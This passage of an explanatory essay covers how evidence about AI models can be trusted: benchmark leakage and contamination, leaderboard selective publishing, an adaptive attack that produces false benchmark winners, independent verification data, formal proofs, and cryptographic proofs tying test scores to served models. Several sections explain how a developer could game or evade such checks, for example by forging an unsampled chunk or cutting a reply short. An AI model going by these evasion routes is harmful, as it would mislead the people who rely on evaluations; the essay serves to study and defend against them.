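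To test Thresholdout, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 attributes of pure noise and a random label. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in both sets and combined the best 500 into a classifier. The ordinary holdout gave this classifier an accuracy of over 63%, although no classifier could truly exceed 50%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the truth. When the researchers made 20 of the attributes slightly informative, the analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier. Both experiments used synthetic data and settings looser than the proof requires, so they illustrate the method but do not show that the formal guarantee is practical on a small test set.

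Thresholdout also requires someone other than the analyst to keep the holdout file, because an analyst who can open it directly can ignore the budget. This again raises the question of who should keep it.

### How often tests leak

Reuse is one form of leakage, which covers any route by which information from the test data reaches a system during development. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) gathered reports of leakage affecting 294 papers across 17 fields. They sorted the errors into eight types. Some are basic, such as having no test set or leaving duplicates of the same record in both sets. Others take knowledge of the subject to spot. For example, a model may predict high blood pressure using a record that the patient takes blood-pressure drugs. In a case study on forecasting civil wars, they corrected the leakage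 in papers that had reported large gains from complex models. After the corrections, the complex models did not perform substantially better than decades-old statistical methods.

The 294 papers are those in which someone looked for errors and found them, so they cannot be used to estimate the error rate in science as a whole. But they come mostly from researchers with no product to sell. Separating the tester from the developer to remove a conflict of interest would not have caught most of these errors, because they were mistakes of method.

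Language models have an additional problem, because developers train them on much of the public internet, where many test questions and answers also appear. Data scientists call this contamination. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, looked for signs of it in SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real faults in open-source software. They gave models only the written description of a fault and asked which file contained it. The best models named the right file up to 76% of the time, but at most 53% of the time on software projects outside the test. Some of the gap may come from general familiarity with famous projects rather than from having seen the test answers. Either way, a high score on such projects is a poor guide to how the model will do on a company's private code.

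Developers can also gain from choosing which results to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers, and publish only the result they preferred. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 versions were equally good, the best would be expected to score about two standard errors above its true level by chance alone. The researchers also found that training a model on more data from the ranking raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. The ranking's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

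Evidence on ordinary reuse of test data is more reassuring than the theory. In 2014 Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle competitions, where entrants repeatedly see their scores on one test set and are finally judged on another, and wrote that comparing the two scores frequently revealed significant overfitting. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) reports that a later analysis of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions found little evidence of severe overfitting. That analysis deserves more weight than a handful of notable cases because it is larger. The paper also reports that when researchers rebuilt well-known image tests with new pictures, accuracy shifted but the models' relative progress largely held.

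Researchers have several explanations for the gap between theory and experience. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* argues that successive models are much alike, so testing a thousand of them is statistically closer to testing a few. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that the worst possible bias shrinks when each question has many possible answers, as in popular image tests. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt suggested in 2015 that if researchers react only to clear improvements on the current record, most submissions reveal nothing about the test set, so it loses its reliability slowly.

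Allouah and Duchi show that Blum and Hardt's explanation is weaker for modern language-model tests, which score models on many tasks at once. A submission can be the best on one task without being the best overall, and each new best result reveals information about the test set. They prove that with a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with log k, where k is the number of submissions. If the number of criteria is proportional to log k, the test set must grow with √k.

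They also attacked stored copies of four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a random rule for sending some questions to one language model and the rest to another. After thousands of submissions, the attacker combined the rules by majority vote, much as in the coin-flipping example. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall average, the final entry came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials. This happened in 95.2% of trials when the attacker also saw the task-by-task scores of any entry that no earlier one had beaten on every task. The 90th-percentile gap between reused and held-out scores, averaged over the four benchmarks, also rose from 4.1 to 8.4 points.

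The attack used 32,768 submissions on three of the benchmarks and 2,048 on the fourth, far more than a human team would normally make by hand. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same problem. But their result shows that a hidden test set with detailed feedback can produce a false winner even if nobody has seen any of the questions.

### Hidden and fresh questions

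Keeping test questions private prevents contamination unless they leak, but it does not stop a developer from learning through scores. Writing new questions deals with both problems for a while. LiveBench, one of the benchmarks that Allouah and Duchi attacked, regularly replaces its questions so that models cannot have trained on them. The attack still produced a false winner in 88% of trials with detailed feedback, because it worked within one stored version of the test. A benchmark that replaces its questions therefore also needs to limit how often a developer can be scored between replacements.

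The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began the AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026. Organisations with unpublished data submit a dataset and a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. NIST (2026) says the programme is meant to provide a neutral third party, use unreleased data, and measure the state of the art. Unlike most benchmarks, it combines an outside tester with unseen data.

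The programme is still small. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, all of which require a model to interpret images. The first has 641 trials on measurements of quantum dots, tiny structures that trap single electrons. The second has 10,000 trials on whether software has correctly identified variants in a stretch of human genome, and the third has 3,000 on whether video frames show a public-safety emergency. At the launch, NIST had results from one example model. *AITE Test Results* gives its average error rate on the genome task as 0.56, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 0.57, whereas random guessing would average 0.50. A neutral tester is useful here because a developer would have had little reason to publish such a result.

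NIST's *FAQs* caution against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. Hoeffding's inequality has the same limit, because it applies only to the population from which the test examples came. NIST also plans a public leaderboard. If developers resubmit improved models to the same tests, their scores will start to reveal information about the test data, as on any other leaderboard. A buyer also needs to know that the model on sale is the one NIST scored, and blind data cannot show this.

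### What a random split leaves in common

Suppose a hospital has 20,000 X-rays, and a developer trains a model on a random 19,000 and tests it on the other 1,000. This meets the data scientist's standard because the test images had no influence on the model, and the score is within 4.3 points of the truth for X-rays from that hospital, as its staff labelled them. But both sets come from the same scanners and patients' neighbourhoods, and the same radiologists labelled them. If the radiologists overlook a certain kind of fracture, both sets label those patients as healthy, and a model that overlooks the same fractures is marked correct. The bear detector that relied on snow would also pass such a test if the held-out photographs of bears had snow in them.

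Increasing the sample to 100,000 test images would shrink the margin of error to less than half a percentage point, but the error rate could still be wrong for a neighboring hospital. Engineers therefore want test data from a different source as well as data the model has not seen.

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) combine this demand with the data scientist's demand for separate test data in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building a safety case for a trained component, mainly one that learns from labelled examples. It calls for three datasets. The first is development data, which covers what data scientists call training and validation sets. The second is internal test data, on which the developers try candidate models. The third is verification data, about which the developers must know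 nothing. A model is tested on it only after the developers consider the model fit for release.

Unlike the developers, the people who gather verification data aim to find realistic ways the model could fail. A development set tends to represent normal driving, for example, so it is unlikely to include a car with its headlights on full beam in fog and rain, on ice, with another vehicle approaching on the wrong side. Verifiers can also search for gaps systematically. For a system that reads 43 kinds of road sign, Hawkins and colleagues multiply seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction to get 16,856 combinations, then look for those with no example, such as a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning.

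Developers tend to train on any failure they see, which may fix that example but not others like it. AMLAS therefore requires a log of the steps that kept verification data away from the development team.

The separation a project needs depends on how critical the model is, as in the older standards. Hawkins and colleagues mention using data from one or more other hospitals as a degree of independence between datasets, and say that the engineers may also need to be independent of each other, at the level of teams or organisations. AMLAS thus treats independence between datasets and independence between engineers separately, and a project can increase either.

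### SMIRK, a worked case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applied AMLAS to a complete system. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians with a neural network, and it exists only in an industry-grade simulator. The team, from Swedish research institutes and engineering firms, deliberately restricted it to a narrow set of driving conditions. They believe theirs was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its creators.

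The team worked through the six stages of AMLAS, from the safety requirements to tests of the whole braking system, and produced the 34 items of evidence that the method prescribes. The safety case was large even though the system was minimal. The team published the safety case and the software under an open-source licence, so a sceptic can examine both directly, which a passenger in a robotaxi certified under UL 4600 cannot do.

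They found that training on simulated images particularly limited the validity of the negative examples, meaning scenes in which there is no pedestrian and the car should not brake. A simulator contains only the objects that somebody modelled, while real streets contain countless other things that might resemble a person. A separate team could use the same simulator to generate thousands of scenes the model had never seen, but those scenes would leave out the same objects. Only pictures from real streets would test whether the model mistakes those objects for people.

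Borg and colleagues also found that, to choose the final model, the team had to agree on a formula that weighed one kind of mistake against another. An error rate on unseen data does not settle such trade-offs. Braking for no reason can cause a rear-end collision, and failing to brake can kill a pedestrian, so two models with the same number of errors may differ greatly in safety. SMIRK is a less useful example of separation between people, because the team that built it also made the case that it was safe.

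### What each side finds missing

An engineer who reads a benchmark report will ask where the examples came from, who labelled them, which dangerous situations are absent, and what happened to unwelcome results. Hoeffding's inequality applies only if the tester reports the score whatever it is, and a tester whose bonus depends on it may not.

Engineering assessments often contain no measured error rate for the trained component. If the checkers deliberately chose difficult cases, their results can reveal weaknesses but cannot be converted into a failure rate on the road. A model that fails 20% of deliberately hard scenes might fail one ordinary scene in a thousand, or one in a million. To both find weaknesses and estimate the failure rate, the checkers need hard cases and a random sample of ordinary ones.

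The data scientist will also ask how many times the developers have had a model tested on the verification data. Under AMLAS, when a model fails verification, the team may collect more data and train again. If the assessors explain each failure in detail, the developers will gradually learn what the verification data contains, even if the assessors work for a different organisation and never show them an image.

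Dwork and colleagues argue from description length that short answers reveal little, which suggests a way to limit what developers learn from repeated tests. Suppose the assessors say only "pass" or "fail", and stop at the first pass. After nine failures, the developers know only that nine models failed on the verification data. If they have had no other new information, they could have planned their tenth model before the first test. The margin for 10 models fixed in advance then applies, which is 5.5 points on 1,000 random examples, compared with 4.3 for a single model.

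A bare "fail" does little to help engineers make a car safer, which is partly why developers have internal test data. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, the developers study the images their model got wrong, find that many were taken in bright sunlight, and collect more images like them. The images they studied can no longer serve as evidence for an outsider, but the verification data still can, as long as the developers have learned almost nothing from it.

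## Evidence that can be rechecked without trusting its producer

Even with a separate assessor or an unseen test set, outsiders have to trust that the assessor reported honestly or that nobody saw the test questions early. Some computer scientists and mathematicians prefer evidence that outsiders can recheck themselves. If the check is sound, it doesn't matter whether the person or program that produced the evidence was honest, careful or competent.

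### Programs that prove their answers

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that return a certificate with every answer. This certificate is extra output that lets a simple program, the checker, confirm that the answer is right. The certificate that TÜV SÜD gave ABB's safety controller is different because it records a testing company's opinion.

Their first example is a program that decides whether a graph, a set of points with lines joining some of them, can be coloured with two colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, and the user has to trust it. When a certifying program answers yes, it also returns the colouring, and the checker confirms that every line has different colours at its two ends.

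If the answer is no, the program returns a loop with an odd number of lines. Colours would have to alternate around the loop, so after an odd number of steps the starting point would need both colours. The smallest such loop is three people who are all enemies of one another. The checker only has to confirm that the lines exist, form a loop and are odd in number. The user has to understand why an odd loop rules out a colouring, but doesn't need to know why such a loop always exists when no colouring does.

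Mehlhorn and Näher, who co-wrote the paper, came to this idea through a mistake in their software library, LEDA. It included a program that tested whether a graph could be drawn on a flat page without crossing lines. Mathematicians had proved the underlying method correct, and the programmers had tried the program on a small number of graphs. In 1993 a researcher sent them such a drawing of a graph for which the program had answered "no". Mehlhorn and Näher found the bug after some days, then changed the program so that each "no" came with a part of the graph that makes a flat drawing impossible. The later version has about 900 lines of code, and its checkers have 130 in total.

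LEDA's users had accepted the wrong answer partly because they knew the method was sound. Evidence about how engineers developed a program has a similar weakness, since it doesn't show whether any particular answer is right. A certificate lets the user check that, but only for the answer it comes with. As McConnell and colleagues stress, the user still doesn't know whether the program will work on the next input, only that the checker will reject a wrong answer. That is enough for someone who can wait or try another program, but less useful in the chemical reactor, where the shutdown function must produce the right answer in time.

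Certificates suit companies with trade secrets because the user needs to see the checker's code but not the program's. The checker needs its own copy of the original input. Otherwise, a program asked to sort a list could return a different sorted list, and a checker that tested only the order would accept it.

### Checking the election instead of the voting machine

Election officials have to convince people who may trust neither the officials nor the machines. Rivest and Wack (2006) proposed that voting systems should have "software independence", meaning that an undetected fault or change in the software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, suggests imagining an adversary who can secretly replace any of the software. The system is not software-independent if this adversary could change the winner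 with no risk of discovery.

When voters mark paper ballots by hand and a scanner counts them, people can check the result by counting the ballots again. A touchscreen voting machine that keeps only electronic records doesn't allow this check, because there is nothing to compare the records with. Rivest argues that certified software is not a substitute for such a check, because even if officials could prove that a machine was running the certified version, that version could still contain errors.

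Philip Stark and David Wagner took the argument further in a paper that Election Academy (2012) quotes at length. They said an election should produce convincing evidence that it found the real winners, or report that it could not. They argued that certifying the equipment gives less direct evidence of this than auditing the result, and that it raises costs and slows innovation. If the law required audits instead, officials would have a reason to buy accurate machines, because an accurate first count leaves less to count by hand.

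*Evidence-Based Elections* (Appel and Stark, 2020) defines a "risk-limiting" audit as a procedure with a known minimum chance of correcting the outcome if the reported outcome is wrong. Suppose the machines report that candidate A beat candidate B by 60% to 40%. In one simple method, the auditors draw paper ballots at random, putting each one back, and keep a score that starts at 1. They multiply the score by 60/50 for each A ballot and by 40/50 for each B ballot. If A received half the votes or fewer, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The auditors can stop when it reaches 20, and if it doesn't, they count every ballot by hand.

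If the reported shares are right, this takes about 150 ballots on average, regardless of how many people voted. A result of 51% to 49% would take about 15,000. The statistics resemble those of the 3,000 dangerous requests, but here the draw takes place after the machines have reported a result, and outsiders can watch it and read each ballot themselves.

The method works only if the paper ballots are correct. Appel and Stark call software independence "essential, but still too weak", and their example is a touchscreen voting machine that prints each voter's ballot. In an experiment they cite, only 7% of voters noticed when such a machine deliberately changed one vote on each ballot. At that rate, if a hacked machine changed 5% of the votes in a contest, about 1 voter in 285 would notice, and 4.65% of the votes would stay changed. The system is still software independent, because some voters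 would detect the error. But those voters would have no proof, and officials could not tell them from voters who are mistaken or lying.

Appel and Stark therefore want a voting system to be able to produce public evidence that an outcome is untrustworthy if faulty software has changed it, and convincing public evidence that the outcome is correct if it is. A user who sees an AI model give a dangerous answer that nobody else can reproduce is in much the same position as the voter.

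Even hand-marked ballots require some trust in procedure, because someone has to check that officials kept them secure between the vote and the audit. Appel and Stark call this check a compliance audit. It is ordinary process evidence, but observers can follow the handling of boxes of paper more easily than millions of lines of code.

### The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines long, far more than a referee could read, but he released it in Lean, a language for formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean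 Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes formal proofs as proofs checked exhaustively down to the basic rules of logic.

Outsiders confirmed the proof within a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof file, which several checkers accepted. Different people had written the checkers in different programming languages, so they were unlikely to all share a bug. Two of them come with formal proofs, based on ordinary set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. This precaution was reasonable because an earlier bug in Lean could have let a false proof through. The exported file contained only data, so malicious code in the original could not interfere with the checkers.

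In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that the fastest checker took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads and needed about 50 gigabytes of memory. Another took about 28 minutes on 80 threads. Sutherland, who works at MIT, ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool made by the company whose model had found the proof. This conflict of interest matters much less than it would for an auditor's opinion, because Sutherland published the files and the commands, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks without Claude.

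Rechecking evidence can take more computing power than an outsider has. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician, describes an attempt to check a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic had generated. The mathematician's own computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes. An outsider who can run a check only on the producer's machine must still trust the producer to some extent.

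### What people still had to check

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement. People have to decide whether the statement means what they think it means. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns whole numbers a, b and c and any power n of 3 or more:

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

The statement looks right, but it is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of it would pass. A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because its proof will pass. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of those does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so.

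The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually good case. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published a formal statement of it sixteen months before the proof, as part of their work for Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. The zeta function takes a complex number s and returns another. The formal statement is that whenever zeta of s is zero, the real part of s is 1/2, unless s is a negative even integer or 1. A reader has to know that 1 is excluded because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the library has to supply one.

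The Lean and Mathlib communities then used two separate tools to confirm that the theorem Alpöge had proved matched the library's statement exactly. As a result, people had to check only that short statement and the definitions it uses, instead of 17 million lines.

AI has now generated a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the mathematician behind Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The computer verifies the proof, but people still have to validate the statement, which can be a large job.

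### Certificates for neural networks

A neural-network verifier tries to prove that a network's output stays within some limit for every input in a given range, where a test would only sample the range. It can also produce a certificate. Take a very small network that reads two sensors, a and b, each with a value between 0 and 1. It has two internal units and computes its output y as follows:

h₁ = max(0, a − b)

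h₂ = max(0, b − a)

y = 2h₁ + 3h₂

Suppose the developer states that y never exceeds 3. Each unit can reach 1, so bounding them separately only shows that y is at most 5. The verifier has to notice that the two units are never both above zero, and split the inputs into two cases:

| Case | What the network computes | Inequalities to add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a is at least b | y = 2a − 2b | 2 × (a ≤ 1) and 2 × (−b ≤ 0) | y ≤ 2 |
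| b is at least a | y = 3b − 3a | 3 × (b ≤ 1) and 3 × (−a ≤ 0) | y ≤ 3 |

The certificate is the list of cases and the multipliers. A checker confirms that the cases cover every input, works out the network's formula in each one, and adds up the inequalities. These steps don't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers. If the developer had stated a limit of 2.5, the verifier could have returned the input a = 0, b = 1, which gives an output of 3, and anyone could confirm the failure by running the network once. As with the two-coloured graph, the verifier's answer can be checked whether the limit holds or fails.

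The multipliers come from linear programming duality, a general technique that McConnell and colleagues recommend for building certificates. They note that widely used linear programming solvers make rounding errors and sometimes fail. A checker that uses exact fractions catches these errors, but the computer that runs the network also rounds, and a careful proof has to allow for that.

Size is the main difficulty. Each unit of this kind is either at zero or above it, so 30 units have up to 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. Verifiers can rule out many of them early, for instance by showing that a unit never switches within the range in question, but in a bad case both the search and the certificate grow enormously. The checker may remain a short program even when it has to process a very large file, as in the Riemann proof, whose exported file was about 62 gigabytes.

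In McConnell and colleagues' examples, the checker examines a program's answer, so the program can stay private, but checking a certificate about a neural network requires the network's weights, the numbers set during training. Developers who won't release the weights would need something like a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs.

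### Can anyone prove that a model is harmless?

The formal methods that the National Academies reviewed in 2025 did not scale to large networks. They could also guarantee a network's resistance only to some attacks, such as changes to an image that stay below a fixed total size. The Academies considered these classes of attack highly restrictive, since a real attacker can make changes outside them, such as putting a sticker on a road sign.

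They also found it unclear how to specify properties that depend on meaning, such as the presence of a car in an image. Harm is even harder to specify, because whether an answer helps with a dangerous request depends on what the words mean, what the user already knows and what the user intends to do. A developer could define harm as the output of any phrase on a fixed list and perhaps prove that a model never produces one, but the model could still give the same instructions in other words. The proof would be correct, but a reader could easily think it established more than it did, as with the Lean code that left out a paper's main theorem.

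A model's failures are easier to prove than its safety. One dangerous answer that anyone can reproduce disproves the claim that a model never gives dangerous answers, but no comparably short record could prove it.

The effort of writing proofs is now a much weaker objection to requiring them. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on how densely spheres can be packed, took about 20 years of human work and came to 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's system produced its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. If AI can do this for mathematics, engineers may soon be able to prove things about software that nobody would previously have paid to prove. But there is no agreed statement of what it means for a language model to be harmless, and no human-written proof that one is, whereas Fermat's Last Theorem already had an agreed statement and a human-written proof.

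Supporters of formal methods can reply that much of what outsiders want to know is narrower than whether an AI model is harmless, and concerns the ordinary software around it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, has a language called Cedar for writing rules about who may do what in a computer system. According to the Lean project's website, AWS engineers write a model of Cedar in Lean, prove security properties of it, and then run the model and the production code on the same inputs to see whether they agree. This last step is testing, so the proof covers the production code only as far as that code matches the Lean model.

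A developer could put a component like this between an AI agent and the company's files, so that it checks every attempt to open or delete a file against its rules. A proof that the component never allows a forbidden action would then hold however the agent behaved, and nobody would have to understand the agent's training. This is close to the IET's suggestion of a conventional safeguard around an AI component, with a proof added. The proof covers only what the rules forbid. An agent with permission to read customer records and send email could still send those records to the wrong person, unless somebody had written a rule against it. The customer also has to know that the component in use is the one the engineers verified, which the proof cannot show.

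## Proving that a test was run on the model in use

A developer that publishes a test score usually keeps its model's weights secret, because they cost a great deal to produce and a thief could misuse them. The assessor who wrote the questions wants to keep them secret too, since a developer can train on them. Outsiders therefore see only the score. As South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, a dishonest developer could invent the model's answers or the average score. It could also test one model and sell another, or run the test several times and publish the best result.

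Either party could solve this problem by sharing its secret, but both have good reasons not to. If the assessor sends the questions through the developer's ordinary online service, the developer receives them in plain text. A contract can forbid the developer to keep them, but *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) warns that they could still enter training data by mistake. The assessor could ask for the weights instead, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside assessor who has received a frontier model's weights so that a benchmark could stay secret.

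Developers also have reasons to change the model after the test. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several ways to save money, such as sending customers to a smaller model at busy times, storing the weights less precisely, or dropping the earlier part of a long conversation. Customers cannot detect occasional substitutions like these from the text they receive.

### Commitments and the order of steps

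Cryptographers have a partial remedy called a commitment, a short value that commits the owner to one file without revealing it. The simplest kind uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. The owner adds a long random number to the file before hashing it, so that others can't guess the contents and check their guess against the string. The owner can publish the string now and reveal the file later, and anyone can then confirm that it is the same file.

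An ideal test of the claim that a model helps with at most 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests would use commitments as follows:

1. The developer commits to the weights, and to the instructions, filters and sampling settings that go with them in the product.
2. The assessor commits to 3,000 dangerous requests, the grading method and the pass mark.
3. The two announce the run in a public log, and each contributes to a random number called the seed.
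4. The model answers the requests, the grader marks the answers, and the computer produces evidence that ties the score to both commitments.
5. When the product later answers a customer, the developer can produce similar evidence that the answer came from the committed weights.

The developer has to commit to the model's weights before seeing the test, so that it cannot adjust them to suit the questions. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a method for proving evaluation results, the developer sends this commitment before the auditor reveals the test text.

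The seed matters because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks each one with some randomness. A developer could run a dangerous request again and again until the model happened to refuse. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the answer as

y = F(W, x, r)

where W stands for the committed weights, x for the request and r for a seed that the developer did not choose. For given values of W, x and r there is only one correct answer, so running the request again gains nothing.

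If a developer runs twenty batches and publishes only the clean one, the log will show nineteen announced runs without a result. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026), which describes a method for checking parts of a computation, adds that a retry must count as the same attempt, and that someone has to decide what follows if the developer refuses to continue. Cryptography cannot settle that, because the log looks the same whether the developer's computer crashed or the developer stopped because it disliked the result.

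For the last step, South and colleagues propose "predict, then prove". The product answers at once, and the developer produces a proof later, either routinely or when a customer challenges an answer. Proving answers challenged at random takes much less computation than proving them all, but it supports only a statistical conclusion about the rest.

### Running the computation again

The most direct evidence for a score is a second run by someone else. This takes about as much compute as the first run and needs no new cryptography, but whoever repeats the run needs the weights, the questions and the seed. Re-running therefore suits cases where the weights are public, or where the developer trusts an assessor with all this material, though other outsiders must then trust that assessor.

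Even without any cheating, running the same test on the same model twice can give different answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. On the graphics processors (GPUs) that run language models, the order depends partly on how many requests are being processed at once. The difference is usually too small to matter, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model outputs, and every later token is then generated from different text.

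*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites a study of 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Accuracy on a mathematics test varied by up to 9% between them, even though the model always chose the most likely token. The outputs of reasoning models diverged on essentially every problem, within about the first 100 tokens. In the test of dangerous requests, an assessor who found a harmful answer where the developer had reported a refusal could not be sure whether the developer had cheated or the computer had rounded numbers differently.

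Engineers can remove much of this variation. Thinking Machines Lab wrote GPU programs whose results do not depend on the batch, but their matrix multiplication is about 20% slower. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates text at full speed, replays it in a fixed order and rolls back where the results differ. *Vosti* (2026) defines a deterministic system as one that, for a fixed model, configuration, prompt and sampler state, gives the candidate tokens bit-for-bit identical scores every time. These methods mostly assume the same type of GPU, though the programs in *Accelerating the Mitigation* also give identical results across GPU types.

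When the hardware and software match, the assessor can compare the two outputs directly. *DiFR* (2025) argues that companies use too many kinds of GPU and software for this to work in general, so verifiers will still need statistical checks that tolerate harmless differences. Checks loose enough to allow for rounding may also miss a small deliberate change.

### Proofs that hide the weights

With a zero-knowledge proof, a verifier can check a computation on hidden weights without repeating it. An old trick for checking multiplication shows how anyone can check a computation without doing it again. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a developer states that W times X equals Y, where

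W = [1 2; 3 4], X = [5 6; 7 8], Y = [19 22; 43 50]

with a semicolon between rows. The verifier picks a random column of numbers r, say (1, 2), and multiplies each side by it. On one side, X times r is (17, 23), and W times that is (63, 143). On the other, Y times r is also (63, 143). If the developer had changed the 50 to 51, the second side would have come to (63, 145). A false Y passes only if the random numbers happen to cancel the error. When the verifier draws them from two billion possible values after seeing Y, the chance of that is at most one in two billion. For large matrices, this check takes far less work than the multiplication.

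The verifier in this example has to know W. Zero-knowledge systems remove this requirement by using special commitments that let the developer prove the value of a random combination of the hidden weights, with masking so that the results reveal nothing about the weights. Steps other than multiplication need further techniques. Together, these methods make a proof take much more computing power than the computation it covers.

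South and colleagues built a system for ordinary neural networks in 2024. The largest language model in their main results had about 250,000 parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Proving one token took 2,781 seconds, and checking the proof took under three seconds. If the model gave 100-token answers to 3,000 requests, the proofs would take one machine about 26 years at that speed, though many machines could share the work.

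The cost of these proofs has fallen sharply. Solberg's system proved the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B's computation on a 4,096-token sequence in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. At that rate, proofs for 3,000 such requests would take a little over three days and cost about $190. Each proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the ordinary computation, which is tolerable for a single test but not for every answer in a busy product. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so the system is meant for models whose weights are already public.

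The largest model in any of these trials is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. That trial used FlashProve, a system that Anthropic and academic researchers released in November 2026 and that does hide the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way for a company to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model. According to Song, whose own system is a rival, proving with FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary installation takes to read the same text.

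A buyer of such a proof needs to know what it covers. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof checks one token by default, and an optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. It does not check random sampling, and a reply that the developer cut short passes as a complete one. This could decide the result for the dangerous requests, since a developer could cut off an answer just before the harmful part. Solberg's proofs cover the whole reply, the stopping rule and the use of the seed.

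### The proved model and the served model

These systems work with whole numbers, but companies normally serve models that use rounded decimals, so the proofs are about a whole-number conversion of the model. Solberg's conversion of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same likeliest token as the original at 86.3% of positions. On two newer models, the conversion stays within 1.7 points of the original on tests of knowledge and arithmetic, so it does little damage to general ability. But a claim about 1 failure in 1,000 depends on rare answers, and neither comparison shows that the original and the conversion fail in the same cases.

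Solberg would have the company serve the whole-number version. Song would leave the served model unchanged and prove that each sampled step falls within the rounding error its hardware should produce. Song's fastest prototype took 450 seconds of GPU time to prove a response from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and Song has not yet proved that this version hides the weights. With the default settings, the company could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch a company that uses a cheaper model for whole responses.

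Checking only a sample of the computation is the main way to speed up these proofs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cuts the time from minutes to milliseconds on a 7-billion-parameter model but gives a weaker guarantee. Lim and Yong divided a run of a 70-billion-parameter model into 163 chunks and had the developer commit to the values passing between them. They then proved only the first, the last and three random chunks, which took 21 minutes.

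If one of the other 161 chunks is false, an audit that checks three of them at random has a 3/161 chance of finding it, or about 1.9%. Raising that chance to 95% would take 160 independent audits of the same fault. Someone other than the developer must also make the random choice, after the developer has committed. Lim and Yong found that a cheat who could compute the choice in advance could try a new forgery every 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2, a small model, until the sample missed the false part.

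Sampling works well for catching a company that switched models, because nearly every chunk is then false, but it works poorly for the test of 3,000 requests, where one harmful answer disproves the claim. If a developer altered only that answer and managed to confine the forgery to one chunk, Lim and Yong's sample would miss it 98% of the time. Full proofs are therefore easier to justify for a one-off safety test than for everyday service.

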